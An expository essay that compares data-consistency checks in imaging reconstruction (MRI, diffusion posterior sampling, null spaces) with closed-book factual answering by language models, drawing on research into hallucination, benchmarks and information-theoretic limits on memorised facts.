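# Closed-book factual answering: what can a language model's answer be checked against when there is no input?

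## How does imaging check a reconstruction, and what is a closed-book answer?

Image reconstruction means computing a picture of an object from indirect measurements of it. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for example, a scanner records radio signals from the brain, and software computes an image from them. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, and people often ask such models factual questions. Both systems sometimes produce plausible but false detail, which researchers in both fields call hallucination.

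Software can partly check a reconstructed image by simulating the scan that the pictured object would have produced and comparing it with the scanner's actual recording. When a language model answers from memory, there is no such recording to compare the answer with. Whether anything else can replace the recording depends on exactly what the imaging check does, which is less than one might assume, and on where the model's answer comes from.

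### Two pixels and one number

Imaging researchers write the problem as

y = A(x) + n

where x is the object, y is the data that the instrument recorded, and n is noise. A is the measurement operator, or forward operator: the known rule that says what data an instrument would record from a given object. Daras, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, list many examples. When the task is to fill in missing parts of a photograph, A is a mask that keeps some pixels and drops the rest. In fast MRI, A turns the picture into spatial frequencies (a Fourier transform) and drops the ones that the scanner had no time to record. In computed tomography (CT), A adds up the material along straight lines through the body, often from a limited set of angles. Running A forwards is routine. The inverse problem is to get from y back to x, and it is hard because A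 has usually thrown something away.

A reconstruction can be checked for data consistency, meaning agreement between the recorded data and the data that the reconstruction would have produced. Suppose an object has two pixels, and a noiseless detector records only their sum, 10. The images (7, 3) and (5, 5) would both have given 10, so both pass, even though they differ. The image (7, 4) would have given 11, so it fails. Without knowing the true object, software can compute the mismatch as a residual, the size of y − A(x̂), where y is the recorded data and A(x̂) is the data that the reconstruction x̂ would have produced.

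Adding 1 to the first pixel of (7, 3) and taking 1 from the second leaves the sum at 10. The direction (1, −1) spans this detector's null space, which is the set of differences between objects that leave the recorded data unchanged. If brightness must be a non-negative whole number, eleven images fit the reading, from (0, 10) to (10, 0). They form the feasible set, which *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) defines as the possible objects that could have produced the measurement with some admissible noise. Noise makes the set bigger. If the detector can be off by 1, the set also includes (7, 4).

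To pick one image out of eleven, software needs a prior, which is what a system takes to be likely before it sees any data about the case. If neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, (5, 5) is a sensible guess. It may still be wrong, and further study of the number 10 won't reveal the mistake, but a second detector would. If that detector records the first pixel minus the second and reads 4, only (7, 3) fits both readings. Radiologists do something similar. Iagaru and colleagues reproduce two patients' scans from a clinical study. In both patients, AI-accelerated MRI introduced marks in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease, and radiologists needed other scans from the same examinations to confirm that there was no lesion.

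### Steering a picture toward the data

Many current methods get their prior from a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. If it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, it produces a new, realistic image. A diffusion model trained on brain scans will produce a believable image of a brain, but not of a particular patient's brain, so the information about the patient has to come from the measurement.

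By Bayes' rule, the probability of an object given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data given that object. Daras and colleagues take the logarithm and then the gradient, which turns the product into a sum of two terms. The first points toward images that are more probable in general, and the second points toward images that match the measurement better.

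Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), the de facto baseline for inverse problems according to *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (2026), turns that sum into a procedure. At each step the network takes the current noisy image and estimates the clean image x̂ behind it. The software applies A to this estimate and computes the squared residual. It then finds the gradient of the residual, meaning the direction of change that would increase it fastest, and moves the image the opposite way:

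next image = denoised image − λ · ∇‖y − A(x̂)‖² + fresh noise

The number λ sets how hard the data pull.

In the two-pixel case, suppose the current estimate is (7, 4). The squared residual is (10 − 11)² = 1, and its gradient is (2, 2), because raising either pixel increases the excess by the same amount. Subtracting a quarter of the gradient gives (6.5, 3.5), which sums to 10, so the residual is now zero. If the true object was (7, 3), more steps will not help, because the gradient always points along (1, 1) and the remaining error lies along (1, −1). In the full algorithm, the gradient also passes back through the denoising network, which can move the image in the null direction as well. That movement depends on which pixels tended to go together in the training images, so it again reflects the prior.

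The steering is also approximate. In *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) studied small problems for which they could compute the correct distribution of images and compare the samplers with it. Two relatives of DPS returned some images that were probable under the prior but inconsistent with the measurement, even when given the exact prior. DPS itself could err toward the prior or toward the data, depending on the step size. Anyone who has y and A can detect an image that contradicts the measurement by computing its residual. A subtler problem, which *DAPS++* (2025) reports from several recent studies, is that DPS behaves more like a search for the single most probable image than like a fair draw from all the plausible ones, so one clean output may not show how many other images would have passed the same check.

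### What the residual misses

*On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021) formally describes which errors the data can expose. It splits a reconstruction into a measurement component, which the data can determine stably, and a null component, which only a prior can supply. For the toy detector, (7, 3) splits into (5, 5) plus (2, −2). The reading of 10 fixes the (5, 5) but does not constrain the (2, −2).

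They then define a hallucination map for each component. The measurement-space map takes the reconstruction's measurement component and subtracts the stable estimate computed directly from the data. If the software returns (7, 4), its measurement component is (5.5, 5.5), the data give (5, 5), and the map shows an error of (0.5, 0.5). This calculation needs no ground truth, but the null-space map does because it subtracts the true object's null component from the reconstruction's. If the software returns (9, 1) and the truth is (7, 3), the null components are (4, −4) and (2, −2), so the error is (2, −2). Someone who doesn't already know the truth can't calculate this error, and (9, 1) looks perfect to them. Iagaru and colleagues describe this need for a ground-truth image as a practical obstacle to using the method.

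The null-space map ignores pixels where the reconstruction has no null component. So a reconstruction of (5, 5) counts as free of hallucination even when the truth is (7, 3), because the software added nothing, although each pixel is wrong by two units.

A prior does more damage in the null space when the patient doesn't resemble the training set. Bhadra and colleagues simulated an MRI scanner that recorded a third of the usual frequency lines, and trained a U-Net (a common image-to-image network) on 2,500 images of adult brains. They compared it with two methods that don't learn from training images. In the regions that the null-space maps flagged, they measured structural similarity to the true image, where 1 is a perfect match. On adult brains, the U-Net had a median of 0.84, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for the other two methods. On scans of children with epilepsy, its median fell to 0.75,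 compared with 0.73 and 0.76, so it lost nearly all of its advantage.

The same simulations showed that the method depends on A being correct. Phase noise, which the researchers had added to imitate an imperfect model of the scanner, produced a false structure that the null-space map did not flag.

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling et al., 2020) gives a reason to doubt that better training could remove the problem. If a method accurately recovers two objects whose difference lies close to the null space, it is more accurate than the data can support, and it becomes unstable. Small changes in the data then produce large changes in the picture, and some inputs will yield false positives and false negatives.

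Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, tested the limits of the consistency check by planting false structures in reconstructions of 1,450 brain MRI slices. One set contradicted the measurement and another agreed with it. They call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, terms that have also been used in language research. In the relevant patches, ordinary DPS reconstructions had a mean squared error of 0.006 against the measurement. The contradicting set had an error of 0.039, which is easy to spot. The agreeing set had an error of only 0.003, lower than the ordinary reconstructions, although its error in the image itself was almost double theirs (0.041 against 0.022). Two experts who saw planted and ordinary images mixed together identified them correctly 50.5% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

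A good prior can still make such errors rarer. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) uses a data-consistency term to correct what contradicts the scan and leaves the rest to the diffusion prior. The combined system cut errors in the estimated volume of several small brain structures by more than 15%, but that result is an average over many brains and does not separate the effect of the prior from that of the data-consistency term. For one patient, the residual still does not show whether a guess in the null space is right.

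### Where a language model's answer comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. Then the network runs again on the longer text, and so on until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

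p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If someone asks such a model when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened, it might put most of its probability on the tokens that spell 1890, which is correct, and a little on 1889. If it samples 1889, the sentence reads just as well.

Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model answers. In the main phase of training, an algorithm runs the network on a stretch of real text, measures the probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Over trillions of tokens, much information about the world ends up in the weights, because a fact such as the bridge's opening in 1890 helps to predict sentences about the bridge. But the weights normally contain no separate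 entry for the bridge that a person could read. Whatever the model retains about it is stored in the same weights as everything else. Information held in a model's trained weights, as opposed to text supplied with the question, is called parametric memory.

Closed-book answering means answering a factual question from parametric memory, the knowledge stored in a model's weights, without documents or tools. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Without tools this is still closed-book, because the model generates the reasoning token by token from the same weights, just as it generates the answer.

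A language model summarises a document by the same process, but with the document in its input. The probability of every later token then depends on the document, and a reader can check the summary against it line by line. When a model answers with search, software fetches pages when the question is asked and adds them to the input, a step called retrieval. In both cases the model still uses its weights to generate the text, and content from parametric memory can still appear in the answer.

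Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, test the three situations separately. Their closed-book test has 2,104 short questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, so the models have probably met the facts in training. A second test lets the model use a search tool, and a third asks for long answers that stick to a supplied document. These are accuracy scores, in percent, for some leading models of late 2025:

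| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

The questions differ from column to column, so the gap between two columns does not measure what search adds. Comparing models within a column is fairer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than half as much as Gemini 3 Pro from memory but came within 11 points of it with search, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro on supplied documents. Answering from memory, with search, and from supplied documents look like separate abilities. Accuracy alone also does not distinguish abstentions, such as "I don't know", from false answers.

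Testers score a closed-book answer by comparing it with a reference answer they already have. Someone who asks the question because they want to know the answer has no reference answer to compare it with. Testers' reference answers can also be wrong. Some were wrong in an earlier OpenAI test of short factual questions, which is partly why Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it as *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 questions.

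## What is missing when a model answers from memory?

A scanner's recording can serve as a check because it depends on the patient. A tumour usually changes the signal that the coils pick up. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, quantifies this dependence as sensitivity, which is the change in a measuring system's reading divided by the change in the quantity it measures. The two-pixel detector has a sensitivity of 1 to its first pixel, because raising that pixel by 1 raises the reading by 1. Its sensitivity to any change in its null space is zero.

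One test of whether something measures a fact is whether the data would have been different if the fact had been different. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead": a calibrated laboratory assay, and a text-only language model that produces the sentence because such numbers are common in such reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but if the sample had contained more lead, only the assay's figure would have changed.

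Philosophers have applied a similar test to knowledge. Becker and Black trace it to Fred Dretske, Alvin Goldman and Robert Nozick in *The resilience of sensitivity*. In its simple form, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* applies the idea to a lottery. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure that their ticket will lose may well be right, but they would have had the same reasons if the ticket had been the winner. They have the odds, which are a prior, but no information about the draw. One can accept this point about data without accepting the theory of knowledge.

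### A schoolteacher's birthday

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of Maria Tessaro, an invented village schoolteacher, and the model has no tools. The answer must be a date, but the question fits all 365 equally well, leaving leap days aside. The person would have typed the same words whether Tessaro was born on 14 March or 9 October.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, but the question contained nothing that would show this.

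Kalai and colleagues also mention that the correct date is in autumn. This remark is a coarse measurement of the birthday, because they would have written something else if it had been in July. The measurement operator maps a date to its season. It maps the model's three answers to summer, summer and winter, so all three fail the data-consistency check. If autumn means September to November, the remark shrinks the feasible set from 365 dates to 91.

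Bayes' rule shows the difference between the question and the remark. Let d be a possible birthday and q the words of the question. Then

p(d | q) = p(q | d) · p(d) / Σ p(q | d′) · p(d′)

where the sum runs over all 365 dates d′. The term p(q | d) is the probability that the asker would type these words if the birthday were d. Since the wording doesn't depend on the birthday, this probability is the same number c for every date, and it cancels:

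p(d | q) = c · p(d) / (c · Σ p(d′)) = p(d)

The last step holds because the prior probabilities of the 365 dates add up to 1. The posterior, or the probability after seeing the question, therefore equals the prior. If the prior is flat, each date has a probability of 1/365, or 0.27%, both before and after. In Kalai's case, the remark about autumn has a probability of 1 if the birthday is one of the 91 autumn dates and 0 if it is one of the other 274. The same formula then raises the probability of each autumn date to 1/91, or 1.1%, and lowers the rest to 0.

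The name in the question only identifies whose birthday the asker wants, as a patient number on a scan request identifies the patient. p(d) is already the prior for that person. For Albert Einstein, a good model's prior has a sharp peak at the correct date, 14 March. The information behind that peak was in the weights before anyone asked. Whether the training data can therefore count as the measurement is a separate and harder question.

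Imaging software without data would be in the same position as a model answering from memory. *Predicting 3D structure by latent posterior sampling* (2026) adds a likelihood term at each sampling step to fit the object to the data. Without that term, the software would return a realistic object drawn from the prior alone.

If a model has no information about a person, its predictions should match the statistics of the general population. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that models don't always do this. They trained small language models on synthetic biographies that gave each person's birth date, birthplace, university and other details. They compared the models with a "no knowledge baseline", the best possible score for a model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about any individual. Early in training the models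 reached this baseline and stayed there for a while. Then they began to learn facts about individuals, and at the same time they began to make overconfident predictions about people who had not appeared in training. Population statistics were still the best available guess for these people, but nothing in the input could correct the models when their predictions departed from those statistics.

### How wrong can a consistent answer be?

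A measurement can limit the size of an error even if it can't eliminate the error. Iagaru and colleagues prove such a limit. They call any reconstruction method a decoder, and call its output realistic if it belongs to the set of objects that could occur.

Now take every pair of realistic objects that could have produced the same data, and measure the distance between the two. The largest such distance is the worst-case kernel size:

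Kersize = sup ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs with F(x, e) = F(x′, e′)

Here F(x, e) is the data that object x produces with noise e, and "sup" is the least upper bound, which for a finite list is the largest value.

A data-consistent decoder with realistic output cannot invent a detail larger than this. The true object and the reconstruction both fit the data, so they are one of the pairs, and the distance between them can't exceed the largest distance for any pair.

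Two objects that produce the same data give the decoder the same input, so for one of them, any single output is wrong by at least half the distance between the two. Iagaru and colleagues also prove that if a consistent decoder's outputs for given data cluster tightly enough, it will hallucinate details of sizes up to half the width of the feasible set. A better algorithm does not remove this limit; that requires changing the forward problem, for instance by recording more informative data.

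Their theory is about signals such as images, but the same arithmetic works for dates. Suppose the days of the year are numbered from 1 to 365, and a damaged but reliable register shows only the month of Tessaro's birth, March. Any date in March is then a consistent answer. Two dates in March differ by at most 30 days, so the worst-case kernel size is 30 days, and a consistent answer can be wrong by at most that much. No method can guarantee an error below 15 days, and always answering with the 16th of the month guarantees an error of at most 15 days.

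Without the register, there are no data to rule out any date in the year. The feasible set is therefore the whole year, and the worst-case kernel size is 364 days. The guarantee still holds, since no two dates in the year are more than 364 days apart, but it is useless. Answering 2 July gives the smallest worst-case error, which is 182 days.

For many questions there is no natural distance, and the feasible set is every plausible answer. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). All the titles and years were wrong, but all three answers looked like real dissertations.

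A good measurement can make up for a gap in the training data. In one of their experiments, Iagaru and colleagues reduced images of handwritten digits to a lower resolution and trained a network to restore them, leaving all the 1s, 3s and 4s out of the training set. Without added noise, no two images in the data set had the same low-resolution version, so the worst-case kernel size was zero. The network restored the first 100 test images without hallucinations and was accurate even on the digits missing from its training set. With more noise, both the kernel size and the number of hallucinations grew. A model that answers from memory about someone absent from its training data has no such measurement, so it has to guess from general patterns.

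They also propose a way to test a single detail in a picture. A user takes a different detail from another image, keeps only the part of the change that lies in the null space, and pastes it into the reconstruction. If the result still looks realistic, the two versions can't be told apart from the data. They added a pineal cyst to a brain scan this way, and a U-Net's reconstruction from the altered scan's data did not show it. When they tried to remove some houses from a satellite image, the houses only blurred because the low-resolution data contained too much information about them, so a user can trust a consistent reconstruction to show something like those houses.

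The same swap is easy to try on a sentence. If "Maria Tessaro was born on 14 March" becomes "Maria Tessaro was born on 9 October", the sentence is just as realistic and fits the question just as well. The same is true of all 365 dates, so nothing in the date resembles the houses. The method is harder to apply to pictures, because nobody has a complete list of realistic brain scans, and researchers with a finite collection can only estimate the width of a feasible set from below.

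### Which parts come from the prior?

Most reconstructed images draw on both the data and the prior, in proportions that vary across the picture. Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, developed a method that maps these proportions and presented it at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. For each pixel, the software calculates how sharply the probability of the data falls as the pixel's value moves away from the solution. It does the same for the prior probability. A sharper fall means more information about the pixel. The hallucination score is the difference:

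score = information from the prior − information from the data

A positive score marks a pixel as prior-dominated, and therefore prone to hallucination.

One test of the method used an image of a galaxy with the right half of the data deleted. A diffusion model trained on about 600,000 examples of galaxy shapes filled in a reasonable right half. The score map attributed the left side to the data and most of the right side to the prior. In a second test with the full image, the bright centre came mainly from the data and the faint edges mainly from the prior.

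In a closed-book answer the data term is zero everywhere, as it is in the right half of the galaxy. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) uses a ratio instead of the difference, and calls a direction prior-dominated when the data's information is much smaller than the prior's. For the birthday, the ratio is zero. We can know this before seeing any answer. *Estimating and using information in inverse problems* (2022) notes that its own measure of information depends on the operator and on what the instrument measures, but not on the values it returns.

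"Prior-dominated" does not mean "probably false". In the galaxy test, the score was close to zero near the middle of the deleted half, even though that region had no data either. Sampson and Melchior attribute this to the training set. Most of its galaxies were small, so the prior strongly favored dark outskirts but left the inner region uncertain. The score was therefore highest where the prior was most informative.

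The same would happen with birthdays. If the prior is roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ days, its information is 1/σ², so the score is 1 for a famous person with σ = 1 and 0.0001 for Tessaro, with σ = 100. The method would flag the famous birthday, which is probably right, 10,000 times as strongly as the guess at Tessaro's. The score shows where an answer came from but not how often such answers are wrong, which is a statistical question.

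A model can put 95% of its probability on one date whether it is well informed or badly mistaken, so its confidence alone doesn't show which it is. Sampson and Melchior point out that the standard deviation of the posterior shows how uncertain the final result is but not whether the data or the prior determined it.

### Questions that contain some of the answer

The wording of a real question can be weak evidence about the facts, because it reflects what the asker believes. Someone who asks "In which year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" believes that she won at least two, which is some evidence that she did, but the wording gives no evidence about the year. The asker may also be wrong. "When did the Forth Bridge collapse?" presupposes a collapse that never happened, and a model that treats the wording as reliable will make up a date.

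Even a name can carry information about a birthday. Parents sometimes call a child Noel because he was born at Christmas. Suppose the name is ten times as common among boys born on 25 December as among boys born on any other day. With a flat prior over 365 days, the probability that a man called Noel was born on 25 December rises from 0.27% to 10/(10 + 364), or 2.7%. The other 364 dates still share more than 97% of the probability.

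Some closed-book tasks come with everything needed to check the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The prompt passes the counterfactual test because it would have been different if the word were different. The correct answer is one, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 7. The models got it wrong even though the prompt contained the data, but a reader could catch the mistake by counting the letters, without looking anything up.

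For mathematics, the test should vary the question rather than the answer, because 17 × 23 could not have been anything but 391. Changing the factors generally changes the product, so the input does determine the answer. Similarly, a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof by fixed rules, can confirm a model's proof no matter how the model found it.

Developers can also use such a checker during training. Reynolds notes that the checker then corrects the model's errors, but only while it runs and only on the subjects it covers. A model that learned arithmetic this way still has no way to check whether a figure reported today is right.

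The argument therefore applies to facts about the world that can't be worked out from the prompt, such as birthdays, but not to answers that follow from the prompt by counting, logic or arithmetic.

### No instrument, or one that returns nothing?

A closed-book question has no measurement operator. Mathematically, this is equivalent to having an operator that returns zero for every object, A(x) = 0, with recorded data that are also zero. Every difference between objects then lies in the null space, the likelihood is constant, and the feasible set contains every plausible answer. The residual is zero for 14 March, for 9 October and for every other date, so a perfect data-consistency score is automatic and can't help distinguish the correct date from the others.

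However, the two descriptions suggest different remedies. If the problem is an instrument that returns nothing, the obvious remedy is to get some data and change nothing else. This works in MRI. If a scan is too sparse, the team can record more frequencies, because the physics of the scanner already determines how the new data relate to the image.

Without an operator, data are not enough. Someone also has to work out how the data would have differed if the fact had been different. Suppose a web page gives Tessaro's birthday as 14 March. If its author copied the date from the birth register, the page would have said 9 October had she been born then, but if the author made the date up, it would have said 14 March whenever she was born. The text is the same in both cases, but it measures her birthday only if the date was copied from the register.

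*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) considers using a language model as a measuring instrument. Researchers treat the model's probabilities for various phrases as readings that depend on outside evidence. The paper argues that this calls for a proper statistical experiment, in which the researchers declare what they want to estimate and how the readings depend on it. In closed-book answering, there is no outside evidence for the readings to depend on.

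A model with neither data nor an operator can still report its prior honestly. Imaging software can do this by producing a blurred picture. In a satellite experiment by Iagaru and colleagues, the decoder's worst-case errors were close to the theoretical minimum. They take this as a sign that it was predicting values near the centre of the feasible set, in effect abstaining from sharp detail. Averaging dates doesn't produce a vaguer answer in the same way. The midpoint between 14 March and 9 October is a day in late June, which is as specific as either date and matches neither. A language model has to express its uncertainty in words, such as "sometime in autumn" if it knows that much, or "I don't know" if it doesn't.

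## Can the training data count as the measurement?

A good language model gives Albert Einstein's birthday, 14 March, from memory. Calling this knowledge a prior obscures its source, since the date appeared many times in the training texts, and those texts go back, through biographies and encyclopaedias, to somebody who recorded the birth. The answer passes the same counterfactual test as a laboratory assay. If Einstein's birthday had been 9 October, the biographies would almost certainly have given that date, training would have produced slightly different weights, and the model would have answered "9 October".

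One can therefore object that closed-book answers do have data behind them. Texts record the world, training compresses the texts into weights, and answering reads the weights back:

world → training texts → weights → answer

On this view, a chain of operators connects the fact to the answer, much as a scanner and its software connect a brain to a picture. One difference from imaging even strengthens the objection, because a language model's training texts may include a biography of the person the question is about, whereas a diffusion model's training data normally includes no images of the patient being scanned.

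Bayes' rule can express this too. Let w be the model's weights, and let p₀(d) be the probability of birthday d for someone who knows nothing about the person. Then

p(d | w) = p(w | d) · p₀(d) / Σ p(w | d′) · p₀(d′)

Here p(w | d) is the probability that training would have produced these weights if the birthday were d. For an ideal reader of the weights, the distribution that looked like a prior when the question was asked is a posterior, already updated by training. For Einstein, p(w | d) is far higher for 14 March than for any other date. For Maria Tessaro, the invented schoolteacher, no training text mentions a birthday, so p(w | d) is the same for all 365 dates and the weights provide no evidence about which is correct. The objection therefore fails for people like her. For facts that the training texts do contain, its strength depends on how much information survives each step.

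In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) apply the data-processing inequality to the chain from the state of the world to the training data to the weights. The inequality implies that each step can lose information about the world but can't add any.

### How much of the world gets into text?

Several researchers describe text as a kind of measurement. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a world that sensors measure, and treat text as a further projection of those measurements. They conjecture that models with enough data and capacity converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the measurements and the text. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence in a corpus as a sample that depends on the experiences of the society that produced it.

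Huh and colleagues tested their idea on pictures and captions from Wikipedia, checking whether pictures that a vision model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its groupings matched those of the vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that this trend levels off with more recent models. Vision and language models agreed on broad categories but organised the details within a category differently, and neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap. So text does carry information about the world, but these experiments concern general structure, not arbitrary details such as a birthday.

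Text also has something like a null space. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if the next token has the same probabilities in both after every possible beginning of a text. No amount of text is enough to distinguish such states. If nobody ever wrote down Tessaro's birthday or anything that depends on it, a world where it is 14 March and a world where it is 9 October are linguistically equivalent.

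A model may lose further distinctions because it learns only from its training texts. Dalla Riva proves that a model can reach the lowest possible training loss while merging two states if the training contexts don't distinguish them. If the birthday appears only in a parish newsletter that the developers never collected, training doesn't push the model to preserve it. Pressure toward simpler models also tends to remove the distinctions that improve prediction least, so a date from one obscure page is more likely to be lost than Einstein's birthday. Dalla Riva checked the theory on very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), using different languages to represent states of the world.

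### How much fits in the weights?

Better prediction allows better compression. Suppose a program has to record the year that follows the words "the Forth Bridge opened in". If the roughly 500 years since 1500 all seem equally likely, it needs about 9 bits. If a model gives 1890 a probability of one half, a good code needs only 1 bit. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes training as constructing a compact representation of the data that supports accurate prediction. In effect, the model's weights now hold the 8 bits that the code saves.

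A model's weights can store a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-family models. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 400 million founding years at 9 bits each, if it stored nothing else. Real models also need capacity for grammar, reasoning and everything else they learn.

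Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training methods can pack skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but not arbitrary facts. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, and newer models of a given size did not recall detectably more than older ones. Li also asked successive models about Hackergame, a yearly computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges, while in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

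If memory is short, a model should make errors even about facts it saw in training. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a lower limit on such errors. Their idealised closed-book test has N questions with K possible answers each. Chance alone decides which answer is correct, so no answer helps to infer another. A learner sees the correct answers to M of the questions, stores what it saw in at most B bits, and then faces questions drawn at random from all N. Its error rate E satisfies

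E ≥ (M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The term on the right covers the questions the learner never saw, which make up a share 1 − M/N of the total. A guess among K equally likely answers is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The term on the left covers the questions the learner saw. B/M is the number of bits available per seen fact, and δ*(r) is the lowest error rate achievable with r bits per fact.

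To find δ*, one starts from the number of bits per fact needed to keep the error rate at D:

R(D) = log₂K − h(D) − D · log₂(K − 1)

with h(D) = −D · log₂D − (1 − D) · log₂(1 − D). Exact storage takes log₂K bits per fact. A store that may contain errors saves h(D) bits because it does not have to record where the errors are. It saves another D · log₂(K − 1) bits because it does not have to record the correct answers in those places. δ*(r) is the smallest D for which R(D) is at most r.

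A store of B bits has at most 2^B states, so it can carry at most B bits of information about the M answers. The learner can recall those answers only from the store, so the recalled answers also carry at most B bits about the true ones. By Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, recalling M random answers with an error rate of D takes at least M · R(D) bits. R(D) therefore can't exceed B/M, and D can't be lower than δ*(B/M). Averaging over seen and unseen questions then proves the bound.

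For example, suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with 10 possible answers, and the learner has seen the answers to 600. Storing each answer exactly takes log₂10, or about 3.32, bits, so storing all 600 takes about 1,993 bits. With at least that much memory, the learner can recall every fact it saw. Only the 400 unseen questions force errors, so the error floor is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the memory is halved to 1.66 bits per seen fact, the lowest possible error rate on those facts is about 0.26, since R(0.262) ≈ 3.32 − 0.83 − 0.83 = 1.66. The overall floor then rises to 0.6 × 0.262 + 0.36, or about 0.52.

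With the smaller memory, the learner could instead store 300 answers exactly and guess the other 300. It would get 45% of the seen questions wrong, but the 300 stored answers would be fully reliable. The ideal code gets only 26% wrong because it spreads the errors over all 600 facts, but every recalled answer then has the same 26% chance of being false, so there is no way to tell which ones are right.

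Wang and colleagues also don't count the memory the learner needs to track which questions it has seen. In the example, recording which 600 of the 1,000 questions it saw would take about 966 bits, nearly all of the smaller memory. Storing when to say "I don't know" can therefore take about as much memory as storing the answers.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real models. They assigned random digits from 0 to 9 to made-up names and fine-tuned open models on these pairs. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the network whose "rank" sets its size. The table gives the error rates of one model, Qwen3-8B, on facts it was trained on. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

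| Facts injected | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Recall got worse as the number of facts grew, though a larger adapter delayed the collapse. Another model, a version of Qwen-32B, had an error rate of about 90% on names it had never seen, however many facts the researchers injected. Errors were less common when questions shared underlying facts. With 8,192 questions, the error rate was 44.7% when every question had its own random answer and 9.1% when each underlying fact determined the answers to ten questions.

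This matches the direction of the bound, but it doesn't show that the adapters were full. The 28,672 digits amount to only about 95,000 bits, and even a rank-4 adapter for a model of this size has millions of parameters. The difficulty of training may explain much of the collapse. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a rough proxy for memory.

### Why would a model invent a fact when it could forget one?

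A model with too little memory for every fact could drop some and abstain when asked about them. Guo and Li explain why training may not produce this behavior. They consider a store that takes a claim, such as "Tessaro's birthday is 14 March", and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the claim is a known fact. Facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, and no pattern distinguishes them from the rest.

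Programmers have long used a data structure called a Bloom filter for a similar job. It begins as a row of zeros. To add an item, a program uses fixed formulas to compute a few positions from it and sets those positions to 1. To look up an item, the program computes its positions again and checks whether they all contain a 1. An added item always passes, but so does an item that was never added if other items have set all of its positions. The filter saves space by not storing the items themselves, so it can't distinguish these false positives from true ones.

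Guo and Li prove that the ideal store of confidence scores makes the same kind of error. They use the logarithmic loss that is standard in training. If c is the confidence, the loss is −ln(c) for a fact and −ln(1 − c) for a non-fact. As facts become a vanishing share of all claims, only one pattern of scores gives the best results for a given amount of memory. Every fact gets the same high confidence, x*. Most non-facts get zero, but a fraction q* of them also get exactly x*. The memory this takes is

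bits per fact = log₂(1/q*)

With 3 bits per fact, q* is one in eight. Even if a training page gave Tessaro's birthday, about 45 of the 364 wrong dates would get the same confidence as the right one. Reducing the expected number of such dates to one takes about 8.5 bits, the same number needed to record one date out of 365.

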